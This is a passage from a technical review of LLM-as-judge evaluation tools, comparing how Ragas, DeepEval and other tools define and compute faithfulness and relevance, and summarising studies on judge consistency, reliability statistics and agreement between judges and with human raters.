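Suppose all four statements in the refund agent's reply are relevant, so DeepEval gives it 1.0. Ragas might generate three questions whose similarities to the customer's message are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.72, which average 0.79. Ragas would give 1.0 only if the embedding of every generated question pointed in the same direction as that of the customer's message, which is unlikely even for an ideal reply. The Ragas score also depends on the embedding model, so switching that model could change the score even if the judge and the answers stay the same.

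For example, human annotators gave an answer in GroUSE about the dome of the Pantheon 1.0 because they considered all of its information relevant, but Ragas gave it 0.723. *ragR* (2026), which implements Ragas' metrics in the programming language R, also reports a higher average from humans than from the software in all three of its experiments. In two of them, each with 30 questions, annotators rated every answer fully relevant. A Ragas relevancy score of 0.8 is therefore not evidence that a fifth of the answer is irrelevant, although it would be natural to read a DeepEval score that way.

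### Missing scores and parser defaults

A judge doesn't always produce a usable verdict. The provider may reject the request, or the reply may be in the wrong format. A reasoning model can also use up its output limit before it reaches the answer. The tool then has to retry, leave the score empty, or substitute a value.

genai4a11's tutorial *RAG Evaluation* defines a custom metric that instructs a judge to return 1 if an answer contains a citation and 0 if it doesn't. The parser then gives a score of 1.0 if the character "1" appears anywhere in the judge's reply and 0.0 otherwise. An empty reply or "Yes" therefore scores 0.0, but "0, because the only source is from 2021" scores 1.0 because the year contains a 1. None of these cases produces an error, so the wrong scores enter the average.

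Suppose the shop scores 100 replies a day, the replies that the judge scores average 0.9, and a parser like this one records 0 whenever the judge returns nothing. If the judge returns nothing for two replies, the daily average is 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.88. If a change in the judge's output format raises that count to ten, the average falls to 0.81. The dashboard would show a drop in quality even though the agent's replies were as good as before.

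Leaving failed scores out avoids this drop but can make the average too high. Suppose 80 short replies would score 0.95 and 20 long ones would score 0.60, for a true average of 0.88. If the judge fails on half of the long replies, perhaps because their lists of claims exceed its output limit, the average rises to 0.91 because only low scores are missing. Showing the number of missing scores next to each average on a dashboard would make both problems much easier to notice.

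In DeepEval's hybrid mode, if a call to Jev fails, the LLM judges that claim instead. This avoids a missing verdict, but one set of results can then contain verdicts from two judges, in proportions that depend on how often calls to Jev failed.

An answer can also lack a score even when every call succeeds. If the judge marks every claim as unsure and the tool excludes unsure claims, the formula becomes 0/0. The same happens when an answer contains no factual claims, which can be common because a well-designed application should sometimes say that it can't answer.

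*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) tested an application on 96 questions about a telecommunications business. The company's documents did not answer 15 of them, so the correct reply to those was something like "I don't know". Suppose an evaluator finds no claims in these 15 replies and gives the other 81 an average faithfulness score of 0.80. Leaving the 15 out keeps the average at 0.80, counting them as perfect raises it to 0.83, and counting them as failures lowers it to 0.68. If the application starts giving such replies more often, the choice of rule could determine whether its faithfulness appears to improve or decline.

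### Direct comparisons of tools

Even metrics that use no judge can give different scores in different implementations. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. Published BLEU scores are often not comparable because implementations differ in how they split text into words, treat capital letters and correct for rare matches. Lucas and colleagues therefore checked 18 metric implementations in their own tool against established libraries. An LLM-based metric's score also depends on the prompt and the judge, so matching the formula is not enough to reproduce it.

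#### GroUSE

In 2024, Muller and colleagues compared Ragas and DeepEval directly on GroUSE, which contains 144 tests in nine sets of 16. The tests in a set share a question, with small changes to the documents or the answer. For instance, the answer distorts a fact in one test and omits relevant information in another. Three annotators estimated the proportion of relevant facts and the proportion of faithful facts in each answer. Both tools then scored the answers with GPT-4 as the judge, and a tool passed a test if its score was within 0.2 of the annotators' average. The annotators never differed from each other by more than 0.125 on an answer.

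Neither tool did well on many of the tests, and their faithfulness results differed significantly. Ragas gave a faithfulness score of 0.75 to an answer about Pluto and Neptune that the annotators considered entirely faithful. The answer included accurate but irrelevant information. With a tolerance of 0.2, one wrong verdict fails the test if an answer has four claims, but not if it has ten.

Muller and colleagues attribute the difference between the tools to their prompts, because they regard the two definitions of faithfulness as similar. But DeepEval's documentation from early 2024 already defined a truthful claim as one that isn't contradicted. If one of an answer's four claims was unsupported but not contradicted, the annotators would have given the answer 0.75, and DeepEval would have failed the test even though it applied its own definition correctly. The different definitions may therefore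 explain part of the gap. The GroUSE results are also dated, since both tools have changed and GPT-4 is no longer either one's default judge or a typical choice.

#### Newer tests

In 2026, Meshkov compared his method with Ragas and DeepEval, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge for all three. He tested them on news summaries and dialogue replies that people had already rated, which he selected to cover the range of human scores more evenly. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each tool's scores and the human ratings, and how far the scores were from those ratings on average (mean error, on a scale from 0 to 1).

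| Human rating | Cases | Ragas, correlation | DeepEval, correlation | Ragas, mean error | DeepEval, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of summaries | 172 | 0.676 | 0.395 | 0.259 | 0.325 |
| Relevance of summaries | 196 | 0.411 | 0.315 | 0.365 | 0.352 |
| Faithfulness of dialogue replies | 198 | 0.171 | −0.052 | 0.516 | 0.367 |

Ragas had the higher correlation in all three tests, but DeepEval had the lower mean error in two of them. On the dialogue replies, DeepEval's scores had essentially no relationship with the human ratings, but were closer to them on average than Ragas's scores were. If human scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a program that always returns 0.5 has a mean error of about 0.25. Both tools had a larger mean error than that in every test, so even the scores that ranked summaries fairly well were poor estimates of the human ratings.

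These results may not apply to the current libraries. Meshkov describes DeepEval as sorting claims into "fully", "partially" and "not", which doesn't match the rule in DeepEval's documentation. He was also promoting a competing method, although its correlation for summary faithfulness was slightly lower than Ragas's.

Brabant applied metrics from Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik to the answers of his telecommunications application. Two people also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance and level of detail, and their ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 (where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). The metrics for faithfulness and hallucination correlated only weakly with these ratings. Brabant expected this, because such metrics compare the answer with the retrieved text, not with a reference answer.

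The study also found large differences between metrics meant to assess retrieval. DeepEval's contextual precision metric had a correlation above 0.5 with the share of reference passages that the application retrieved, even though the metric didn't use those passages. Ragas' non-LLM metrics had very weak correlations. Brabant suggests that this is because they count the edits needed to turn one text into another. A 1,000-character passage that includes a 50-character reference contains all the necessary information, but an exact match would require deleting about 950 characters.

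Brabant warns against using his results to rank the libraries. With 96 questions, the uncertainty is substantial, and he tested only one application. A metric that measured only how easy each question was would correlate with the human ratings, because applications answer easy questions better. But it would give every application the same score, so it would be useless for comparing them. Testing several applications on the same questions would reveal this flaw.

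Tools also don't all produce the same kind of result. *Deepchecks* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own product, compares that product with LangSmith and Ragas on judging whether answers are both correct and faithful. LangSmith and Ragas don't give a single verdict covering both, so the vendor combined each tool's metrics in whatever way gave it the best score. This is generous to the competitors, but a customer would have to find a good combination without knowing the correct labels. None of these comparisons includes TruLens, so they provide no direct evidence of how its groundedness scores compare with faithfulness scores in Ragas or DeepEval.

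### Whether definitions matter more than evaluators

Evidence from another field suggests that definitions can cause more disagreement than evaluators do. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) studied three benchmarks that use LLM judges to assess chatbots' responses to people seeking mental health support. Each benchmark has its own metrics and judges.

Empathy was the only metric that all three benchmarks shared. When Sprigler and colleagues used it to rank responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, followed by GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and humans. The ranking was the same with every judge, except that GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 sometimes swapped places. Ranks changed more when they compared three related metrics with different definitions: specificity, relevance and active listening. For example, one version of Mixtral came fifth out of ten for specificity, second for relevance and third for active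 listening.

Sprigler and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks disagree mainly because they define their metrics differently. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because the two tests didn't always involve the same chatbots. The empathy comparison covered only four sources of responses, while the largest changes in the second test occurred among ten models, several of which had similar scores. For the four sources that appeared in both tests, the different definitions only swapped the order of GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3.

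The study's other results show that the choice of judge can strongly affect scores. When the researchers replaced discontinued judges with newer models and kept the responses the same, scores fell on nearly every metric. In a later test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 judged responses using identical definitions. Gemini gave one chatbot, Samantha 1.11, an average of 2.72 out of 10 for overall quality, while Llama gave it 7.65.

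The definitions also changed the scores. The human responses received 0.73 for specificity, 0.87 for relevance and 0.54 for active listening, so they would pass a threshold of 0.8 only on relevance. Rankings are enough for a developer choosing the better of two versions, but the shop's check compares each reply with a fixed threshold, so the shop needs to keep both the definition and the judge constant.

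## Whether a judge gives the same score twice

If the shop sends the same judge one stored reply ten times, without changing its definition of faithfulness or its scoring prompt, any difference between the scores comes from the judge or the servers that run it. Published tests suggest that judges usually repeat their verdicts on clear cases but sometimes change them on close ones, even with the randomness setting at zero.

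### Why identical requests get different judgments

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one according to the temperature setting. If a judge gives "pass" a probability of 60% and "fail" 40%, then at temperature 1 the software picks at random with those probabilities, and about four verdicts in ten are "fail". At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so every verdict is "pass". When a judge explains its reasoning first, the software picks many tokens before the verdict, and a different token early on can change the verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

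A judge can give different results at temperature 0 because the model's probabilities change slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A provider's server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of additions inside the model. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the verdict when "pass" and "fail" are almost equally probable. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) treats this as the established explanation for variation at temperature 0.

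The model behind a name can also change, because a name such as `jev-latest` is an alias that the provider can redirect to a newer version at any time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used this alias for Jev, the model in DeepEval's hybrid mode, and its main runs did not record which version responded. A separate test on the same day recorded it, and all 2,250 requests went to version 1.13.0. A name that identifies one version is safer. Zhu and Zhang report that, according to Anthropic's documentation, such a name guarantees the same weights (the numbers a model learned in training), but changes to the servers can still cause minor differences in behaviour.

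### Zhu and Zhang's audit

Zhu and Zhang set out to test whether a model could predict from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem whether the answer would be correct. They preregistered the study, fixing their methods and thresholds in advance, including how stable the judging model had to be. The model failed the stability test in both campaigns, so they never tested their original question. Their September 2026 paper covers 52,988 attempted requests, but its two main results are based on 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

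In the first campaign, GPT-4o mini wrote four solutions to each problem. A Qwen model at temperature 0 then read part or all of each solution and labeled it A or B, for correct or incorrect. The researchers ranked the four solutions by the probability the model gave to the label meaning "correct". In an earlier version, swapping the meanings of the two labels tended to reverse the ranking, so they asked each question both ways and averaged the results.

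They repeated a tenth of these measurements during the same run and required a median Spearman correlation of 0.90 between the first and second rankings. The median correlation was 0.400, even though the probabilities changed by a median of only 0.0067, within the permitted 0.03.

The rankings were unstable because many solutions had nearly the same score. The median gap between the two closest scores in a group was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 20 million times smaller than the typical change when the judge scored a solution again. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all correct or all wrong, so the judge had little basis for preferring one to another.

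In the second campaign, the researchers asked the judge to rank ten candidate solutions. At least 24 hours later, they resent 100 of these requests, byte for byte. They required the same complete ranking in 99% of cases but got it in 78%. Every request received a valid reply, and the model name and other details from the provider were the same both times, so nothing in the technical record indicated a problem.

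Most of the changes were small. In half of the 22 changed rankings, only one pair of neighbours had swapped places. The top candidate stayed the same in 95 of the 100 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order. But ten candidates form 45 pairs, and a single swap makes the whole ranking count as different. If each pair independently had a 98.6% chance of keeping its order, the chance of an unchanged ranking would be

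$$0.986^{45} \approx 0.53$$

The actual figure was higher because the changes were not independent. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the data could have reported the same judge as 78%, 95% or 98.6% stable. Zhu and Zhang avoided this by choosing the strictest measure beforehand.

#### Other days and other providers

The judge's rankings varied about as much within a day as between days, which contradicted the researchers' initial explanation of "overnight drift". They sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days and compared every pair of rounds. The median share of identical rankings was 0.805 for rounds on the same day and 0.800 for rounds on different days. A second experiment over five days gave 0.815 and 0.810. Some days were worse than others, with same-day medians between 0.780 and 0.825, but nothing the researchers recorded beforehand would have identified the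 worst day.

They then repeated the test with four providers. Some providers return an identifier called a system fingerprint, which developers might hope to use to detect changes on the server.

| Model | Identical rankings, same day | System fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.879 | One constant value |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.850 | 19 values in one day |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.775 | None |
| Mistral Small | 0.740 | None |

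For every provider, agreement between days was within 0.005 of agreement on the same day. Matching fingerprints did not reliably indicate matching rankings. DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed constant while its rankings changed, and GPT-4.1's rankings matched slightly less often when two replies had the same fingerprint (85.4%) than when the fingerprints differed (88.4%). The table compares only stability, so Mistral's model could still be a more accurate judge than DeepSeek's.

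#### Running the judge on a private server

Zhu and Zhang also tested an open model on a private server. The server ran vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, in a mode meant to make results independent of batch size. When it handled one request at a time, 98.7% of rankings matched exactly. With eight other streams of requests running, the share fell to 89.3%, close to DeepSeek's result. These figures exclude malformed rankings, and counting those as disagreements lowers them to 92.8% and 83.0%.

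The test covered one model, one server and one pattern of load. It showed that load alone can produce instability of roughly this size, although the instability in the commercial services may have other causes. Turning on a setting for repeatable results is not enough, because the one tested didn't give identical rankings even on a quiet server.

A developer who runs the judge privately also has to keep the serving software the same. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on five software packages at temperature 0. Moving Qwen2.5 1.5B from Hugging Face's software to vLLM changed its benchmark scores by an average of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the same move hardly affected the other two models. The benchmarks tested question answering, so the effect on a judge's verdicts could be larger or smaller.

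### Simpler judgments

Most evaluators require much less than a complete ranking. A pass or fail on one reply involves a single decision, and small numerical differences can change it only if the judge is nearly undecided. Zhu and Zhang's candidates were also unusually similar. When they gave the judge one correct solution and nine with deliberate errors, its four passes disagreed on only 19 of 765 comparisons between the correct solution and a flawed one. Those passes ran minutes apart, so the result isn't directly comparable with the same-day figures.

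Other studies found similar stability for simple verdicts. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested 12 models with three prompts each, running every combination five times at temperature 0. The lowest agreement for any combination was 95.54%. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 9B were more consistent than GPT-4o, so consistency is a poor guide to which model judges best.

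The verdicts that change are mostly close calls. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev checked student chemistry answers against grading criteria five times. With two of the question formats, about 3% of its yes-or-no verdicts changed at least once. In every changed case, the average probability of "yes" was between 0.4 and 0.6, within the range that DeepEval's hybrid mode treats as borderline. Luna, an LLM judge, was less stable in a small check, repeating 71 of 82 verdicts.

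*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found the same concentration when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better of two answers, or declared a tie, for 50 prompts. Over ten runs at temperature 0, its choice never changed for 40 of the prompts. For the other ten, any two runs disagreed roughly a third of the time. The overall winner was still the same model in every run.

These results suggest that the judge's verdicts will be stable on the refund agent's clearly supported claims and less stable on its claim about the delivery time, which the policy doesn't mention. Because the reply has only four claims, the score would rise from 0.75 to 1.0 if the judge called that claim unsupported on one run and supported on the next. Even if each verdict had an independent chance of only 3% of changing, the chance that at least one changed would be 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%.

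Scores on a longer scale can also vary between runs. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models each grade the same 15 law exam answers three times at temperature 0. Agreement between a model's own scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Because the study used only 15 answers, the three models could easily rank differently on another exam.

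Averages are steadier than single scores because some of the changes in individual scores cancel out. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 outputs per task ten times on metrics that included faithfulness. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. They were narrow enough to separate a good model from a poor one, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. If the shop's average rises from 0.88 to 0.89 after a change to the prompt, the judge's inconsistency alone might account for the difference.

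### How much of the variation counts as error

A judge that scores identical requests consistently can still change its score when the scoring prompt is reworded. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared how well each of 25 judges agreed with itself on reworded requests and on identical ones. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with graded scores and by at most 0.057 on the others.

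Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, study this with a method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates a student's ability from their answers while allowing for the fact that some questions are harder, or separate strong from weak students better, than others. Here the outputs being scored take the place of the students, and four wordings of the scoring prompt take the place of the questions. One wording is the original, and the others add typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. The probability that wording $p$ gives output $j$ a rating of at least $k$ is

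$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

In this formula, $\theta_j$ is the estimated quality of the output, $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the wording separates good outputs from bad ones, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which an output has a 50% chance of being rated at least $k$. If one wording makes the judge stricter, that wording's $\beta$ values rise and the quality estimates can stay the same.

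The researchers then calculated what they call marginal reliability:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of estimated quality}}{\text{variance of estimated quality} + \text{average uncertainty of the estimates}}$$

A value of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance reflects differences in quality and 30% counts as error. For seven judges at temperature 0, the values ranged from 0.34 to 0.96. They were lowest overall, from 0.34 to 0.53, when the judges scored whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. For groundedness, the criterion closest to faithfulness, they were between 0.70 and 0.73.

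The error term in Choi and colleagues' analysis measures the uncertainty left in the model's estimate of an output's quality after four ratings. They did not send identical requests twice, so an error share of 66% does not mean that two thirds of the scores would change on repetition. Coarse ratings leave more uncertainty, and the understandability scale has only two values. When the researchers replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one for three other criteria, reliability rose to at least 0.90 for every judge.

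High reliability also doesn't rule out sensitivity to wording. When judging images, every judge had a reliability of at least 0.80, but a measure of how much the relationship between ratings and quality shifted with the wording exceeded the study's limit of 0.1 in every case. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was at least 1.0. No judge met both standards on every criterion.

### Three statistics that describe the test cases

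The study treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu (2026; not the Zhu behind the audit) disputes this in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, because reliability depends on the outputs as well as the judge. Suppose a judge's error variance is 0.1. If the quality of the replies has a variance of 0.9, the judge's reliability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. If the shop improves its agent until all replies are similarly good and the variance in quality falls to 0.1, the same judge's reliability drops to 0.5.

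Zhu tested three statistics from classical test theory, which treats an exam score as a true value plus error. These statistics are appealing because a developer can calculate them from a single set of verdicts without knowing the right answers. Zhu built 210 short science answers from known parts, so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge, returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and got 4.72% of the items wrong. Zhu then calculated each statistic twice, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the correct ones.

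| Measure (pass mark of five items) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20, which has no pass mark | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Pass or fail decisions that were actually correct | 0.928 | 1.000 |

None of the three statistics identified the error-free verdicts as clearly better, and two gave them a lower value than the judge's.

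#### KR-20

KR-20 measures whether answers that meet one checklist item also tend to meet the others. With $K$ items, $p_j$ for the share of answers that meet item $j$, and $s^2$ for the variance of the total scores, it is

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

The KR-20 formula has no term specific to the judge. If all answers are about equally good, their totals vary little and KR-20 is low, even if the judge's verdicts are accurate. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

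The nearly identical values in the table are partly a coincidence. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but this judge's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which offset the drop. A judge whose errors cluster this way can therefore appear more reliable on this measure.

#### The dependability index

The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances between scores and a pass mark. It ranges from 0 to 1, so a developer could easily mistake it for the probability of a correct decision. At pass marks from four to seven items, it was between 0.22 and 0.38 below the judge's real accuracy.

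#### Livingston–Lewis accuracy

Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten checklist items as a sample from a larger pool and estimates the probability that a pass or fail would match the result from the whole pool. This is useful for an examination board that could have asked other questions. But the shop wants to know whether the judge correctly applied the shop's actual checklist, and for that purpose the choice of items isn't an error.

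Zhu recommends testing the judge itself by comparing its verdicts with known correct ones, or by varying the wording of its instructions and measuring how much the scores change. Zhu used only the first method on this judge and found that it accepted 10.4% of missing items but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer could rewrite those lines.

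The constructed answers repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, so real replies would probably be harder to judge. The accuracy of 0.928 also excludes the 30 answers without usable verdicts, and counting them as errors lowers it to 0.795.

### Judges that are consistently wrong

Norman and colleagues had 21 judges from nine providers choose between two answers, and collected about 541,000 judgments in all. They measured repeatability by requesting each judgment three to five times at temperature 0. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had repeatability above 0.95 but also strongly favoured an answer because of its position. The researchers point out that a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

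They also turned off response caching for these tests. If the shop's software stores each judgment and returns it for repeated requests, the shop's ten scores will be identical because the judge ran only once.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that more consistent models can make more mistakes. They asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to check whether their own output had it. Models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This kind of consistency differs from giving the same score twice, but a team that uses the same model as agent and judge would depend on it.

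### What fixed settings repair

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the variation from random sampling. Developers have to do this deliberately because the default may be higher, as with Claude Haiku 4.5, where it is 1.0. One provider that Zhu and Zhang tested did not accept 0. A temperature of 0 also hides how uncertain the judge was. A judge that gives "pass" a probability of 51% will pass the reply nearly every time at temperature 0, but fail it about half the time at temperature 1. A few runs at a higher temperature can therefore be more useful than many at 0 for finding borderline replies.

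A fixed seed makes the software repeat the same random draws, but the result is the same only if the probabilities are also the same. Zhu and Zhang's ranking requests used a fixed seed and a temperature of 0, except that Mistral rejected the seed. The rankings from the other three models still changed.

Fixing the model version prevents the provider from replacing the judge without notice. The shop should also store the model name returned with each reply, because it can reveal a redirected alias. A fixed version doesn't prevent variation between servers or batches. It also lasts only as long as the provider offers it, and CARE-MH had to replace some of its judges for this reason.

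None of these settings corrects a biased judge or a badly worded prompt. They also can't guarantee identical verdicts on a commercial service, so Zhu and Zhang propose eight rules for designing evaluations that allow for some instability:

1. Fix the model version where possible, then measure its stability on the real service under realistic load.
2. Run a small pilot before setting any threshold, and simulate how often a good judge and a bad one would meet it.
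3. When ranking outputs, compare only those that differ by more than the judge's normal variation.
4. Prefer continuous scores with a stated tolerance to exact matches.
5. Decide in advance how many judgments to collect and how to combine them, and keep every one.
6. Choose test cases that really differ in quality.
7. Report the judge's measured stability and the exact identity of the model.
8. Make the software stop when it receives something it can't interpret.

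Zhu and Zhang would have learned from a pilot of about a thousand requests that neither of their thresholds was attainable. The shop could reasonably start by scoring a few dozen stored replies ten times each. Ten identical verdicts on one reply are still limited evidence of consistency, because a judge that gave the opposite verdict a quarter of the time would produce them in about 6% of such tests.

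The fifth rule guards against the common temptation to rerun only the failed tests. If a judge passes a borderline reply half the time and the shop reruns every failed test up to twice, the reply has an 87.5% chance of passing (1 − 0.5³). Taking the majority of three verdicts would keep the chance at 50%, which correctly reflects how inconsistent the judge is on that reply.

Combining judgments works well when the judge tends to favor the same outputs but its individual judgments vary. In a simulation based on their ten-candidate rankings, Zhu and Zhang estimated that two combined rankings would match exactly 94% of the time if each used three judgments, and 98% if each used five. Combining judgments helps little when the judge can't distinguish between the outputs. Zhu and Zhang also simulated the four-solution test with up to 500 judgments per measurement, or 748,000 requests in all, and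 none of the 500 trials reached the required correlation.

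## Whether different judges agree with each other and with people

Scoring one reply ten times with the same judge shows how consistent that judge is, but not whether another judge would give the same score. Published figures for agreement between judges range from almost perfect to barely better than chance, largely because some studies compare average scores for whole systems and others compare scores for single outputs.

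### Rankings of systems and scores of single outputs

*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for aspiring magistrates. Four LLM judges scored every answer from 0 to 10 against the official marking criteria. The researchers ranked the models by their average score from each judge and compared the four rankings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when they show no agreement, was 0.984.

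The German benchmark *MÖVE* compared three judges on 200 single outputs per metric and found much lower agreement:

| Metric | Krippendorff's alpha | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness of answers to questions | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Factual correctness of summaries | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Topic match | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Faithfulness | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Noise sensitivity (how often retrieved text leads to incorrect claims) | 0.42 | 0.43 |

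The Spearman correlations are about as low as the alphas, so the judges disagreed about which outputs were better, not only about how strictly to score them. For faithfulness, GPT-4o mini tended to reject an answer unless the context stated a causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences. Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated calls to one judge, depending on the metric.

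Averaging explains much of the contrast with Magis-Bench. In a simple model, each score is the quality of the system plus a deviation specific to that judge and question. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance in quality between systems and $\sigma_d^2$ the variance of the deviations. If the deviations are independent, the correlation between two judges' averages over $n$ questions is

$$r_n = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2/n}$$

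With $\sigma_s^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_d^2 = 1.5$, two judges' scores for single answers correlate at only 0.40, but their averages over 74 questions correlate at 0.98. If the systems differ less, with $\sigma_s^2 = 0.01$, the averages correlate at only 0.33. The models in Magis-Bench had average scores from 1.82 to 6.97, so they were easy to tell apart. Two versions of the refund agent with slightly different prompts would be much harder to rank.

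*MÖVE* and Magis-Bench used different tasks and judges, so averaging may not explain the whole difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan experiments, allows a cleaner comparison because it measured agreement on the same 60 reasoning traces before and after averaging by model. Human experts' scores correlated at 0.65 for single traces and at 0.94 for the averages, so the effect is not limited to LLM judges.

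Judges that rank models the same way can still score them differently, so a pass mark chosen for one judge may not suit another. In Magis-Bench, two judges ranked the same model first, but its average score was 6.45 from GPT-5.1 and 7.43 from Gemini 3 Pro. With a pass mark of 7, the model would pass only when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge.

### Agreement on explicit categories

Judges can agree well on single outputs when the categories are clear. In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether other models had helped with or refused requests to commit research misconduct. The benchmark also included legitimate requests, for which the judges chose between "helpful compliance" and "false refusal". The two judges gave the same label to 96.3% of 20,548 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.942.

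This kappa slightly overstates the agreement between judges. With only two labels, 96.3% agreement cannot produce a kappa much above 0.93, so the calculation evidently pooled all four. The correction for chance therefore assumes that the judges could confuse the two pairs of labels, but they could not, because they received a different prompt for each kind of request. By a rough calculation, kappa for the misconduct requests alone would still be about 0.91, even if every disagreement concerned one of them.

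A detailed checklist can make other judgments similarly clear. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) scored answers to questions about photographs using checklist items such as whether the answer identified a device in a car as a driver monitoring camera. Four judges reached an alpha of 0.867 on 250 responses. The researchers selected 50 responses from each fifth of the score range, so the sample included many clearly good and clearly bad answers, which tends to raise alpha.

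Asking a yes-or-no question does not by itself make judges agree. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a rule-based check on whether the traces of 1,917 agent runs supported the agents' answers. The two methods gave the same verdict in 77.6% of cases, but the judge accepted only 6.4% of answers and the rule 20.9%, so most of this agreement would be expected by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

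The paper concludes that the judge accepted only answers that passed the rule, but not all of them. However, its totals imply that the judge accepted about 76 answers that the rule rejected, and that both methods accepted only about 47. A developer who switched from one to the other would therefore investigate mostly different runs.

### Replacing one judge with another

A developer may replace a judge because a better model is available or the provider has withdrawn the old one. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether such upgrades improve accuracy. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, using GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro as references.

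The judges worked on four datasets with human labels. Three of them required choosing the better of two answers:

- LLMBar has 419 pairs designed to mislead a judge.
- PandaLM contributed 894 pairs on a broad range of subjects.
- Chatbot Arena contributed 1,997 pairs with preferences from users.
- Judge's Verdict contributed 200 technical answers, which the judges rated on three levels.

The researchers ran 18 tests of whether one model was more accurate than the next smaller size or the previous release. After they corrected for the number of tests, only two gains were statistically significant, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. On LLMBar, accuracy rose between these two models from 0.463, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.617. Consecutive MiniMax releases never differed in accuracy by more than 0.022.

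Larger models were sometimes less accurate. The largest Qwen3 model was more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar (0.678 against 0.463) but less accurate on Judge's Verdict (0.530 against 0.595). No judge was best on every dataset. GLM-5.1 was the most accurate on LLMBar (0.900), MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM (0.857) and mimo-v2-pro on Chatbot Arena (0.742). A developer therefore can't assume that the best judge on a public benchmark will also be the best at judging refund replies.

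A new judge can disagree with the old one on many replies even if it isn't significantly more accurate. If it corrects 30 of the old judge's mistakes and makes 30 new ones, its accuracy is the same, but 60 verdicts have changed. A dashboard of failed replies would look quite different after the switch.

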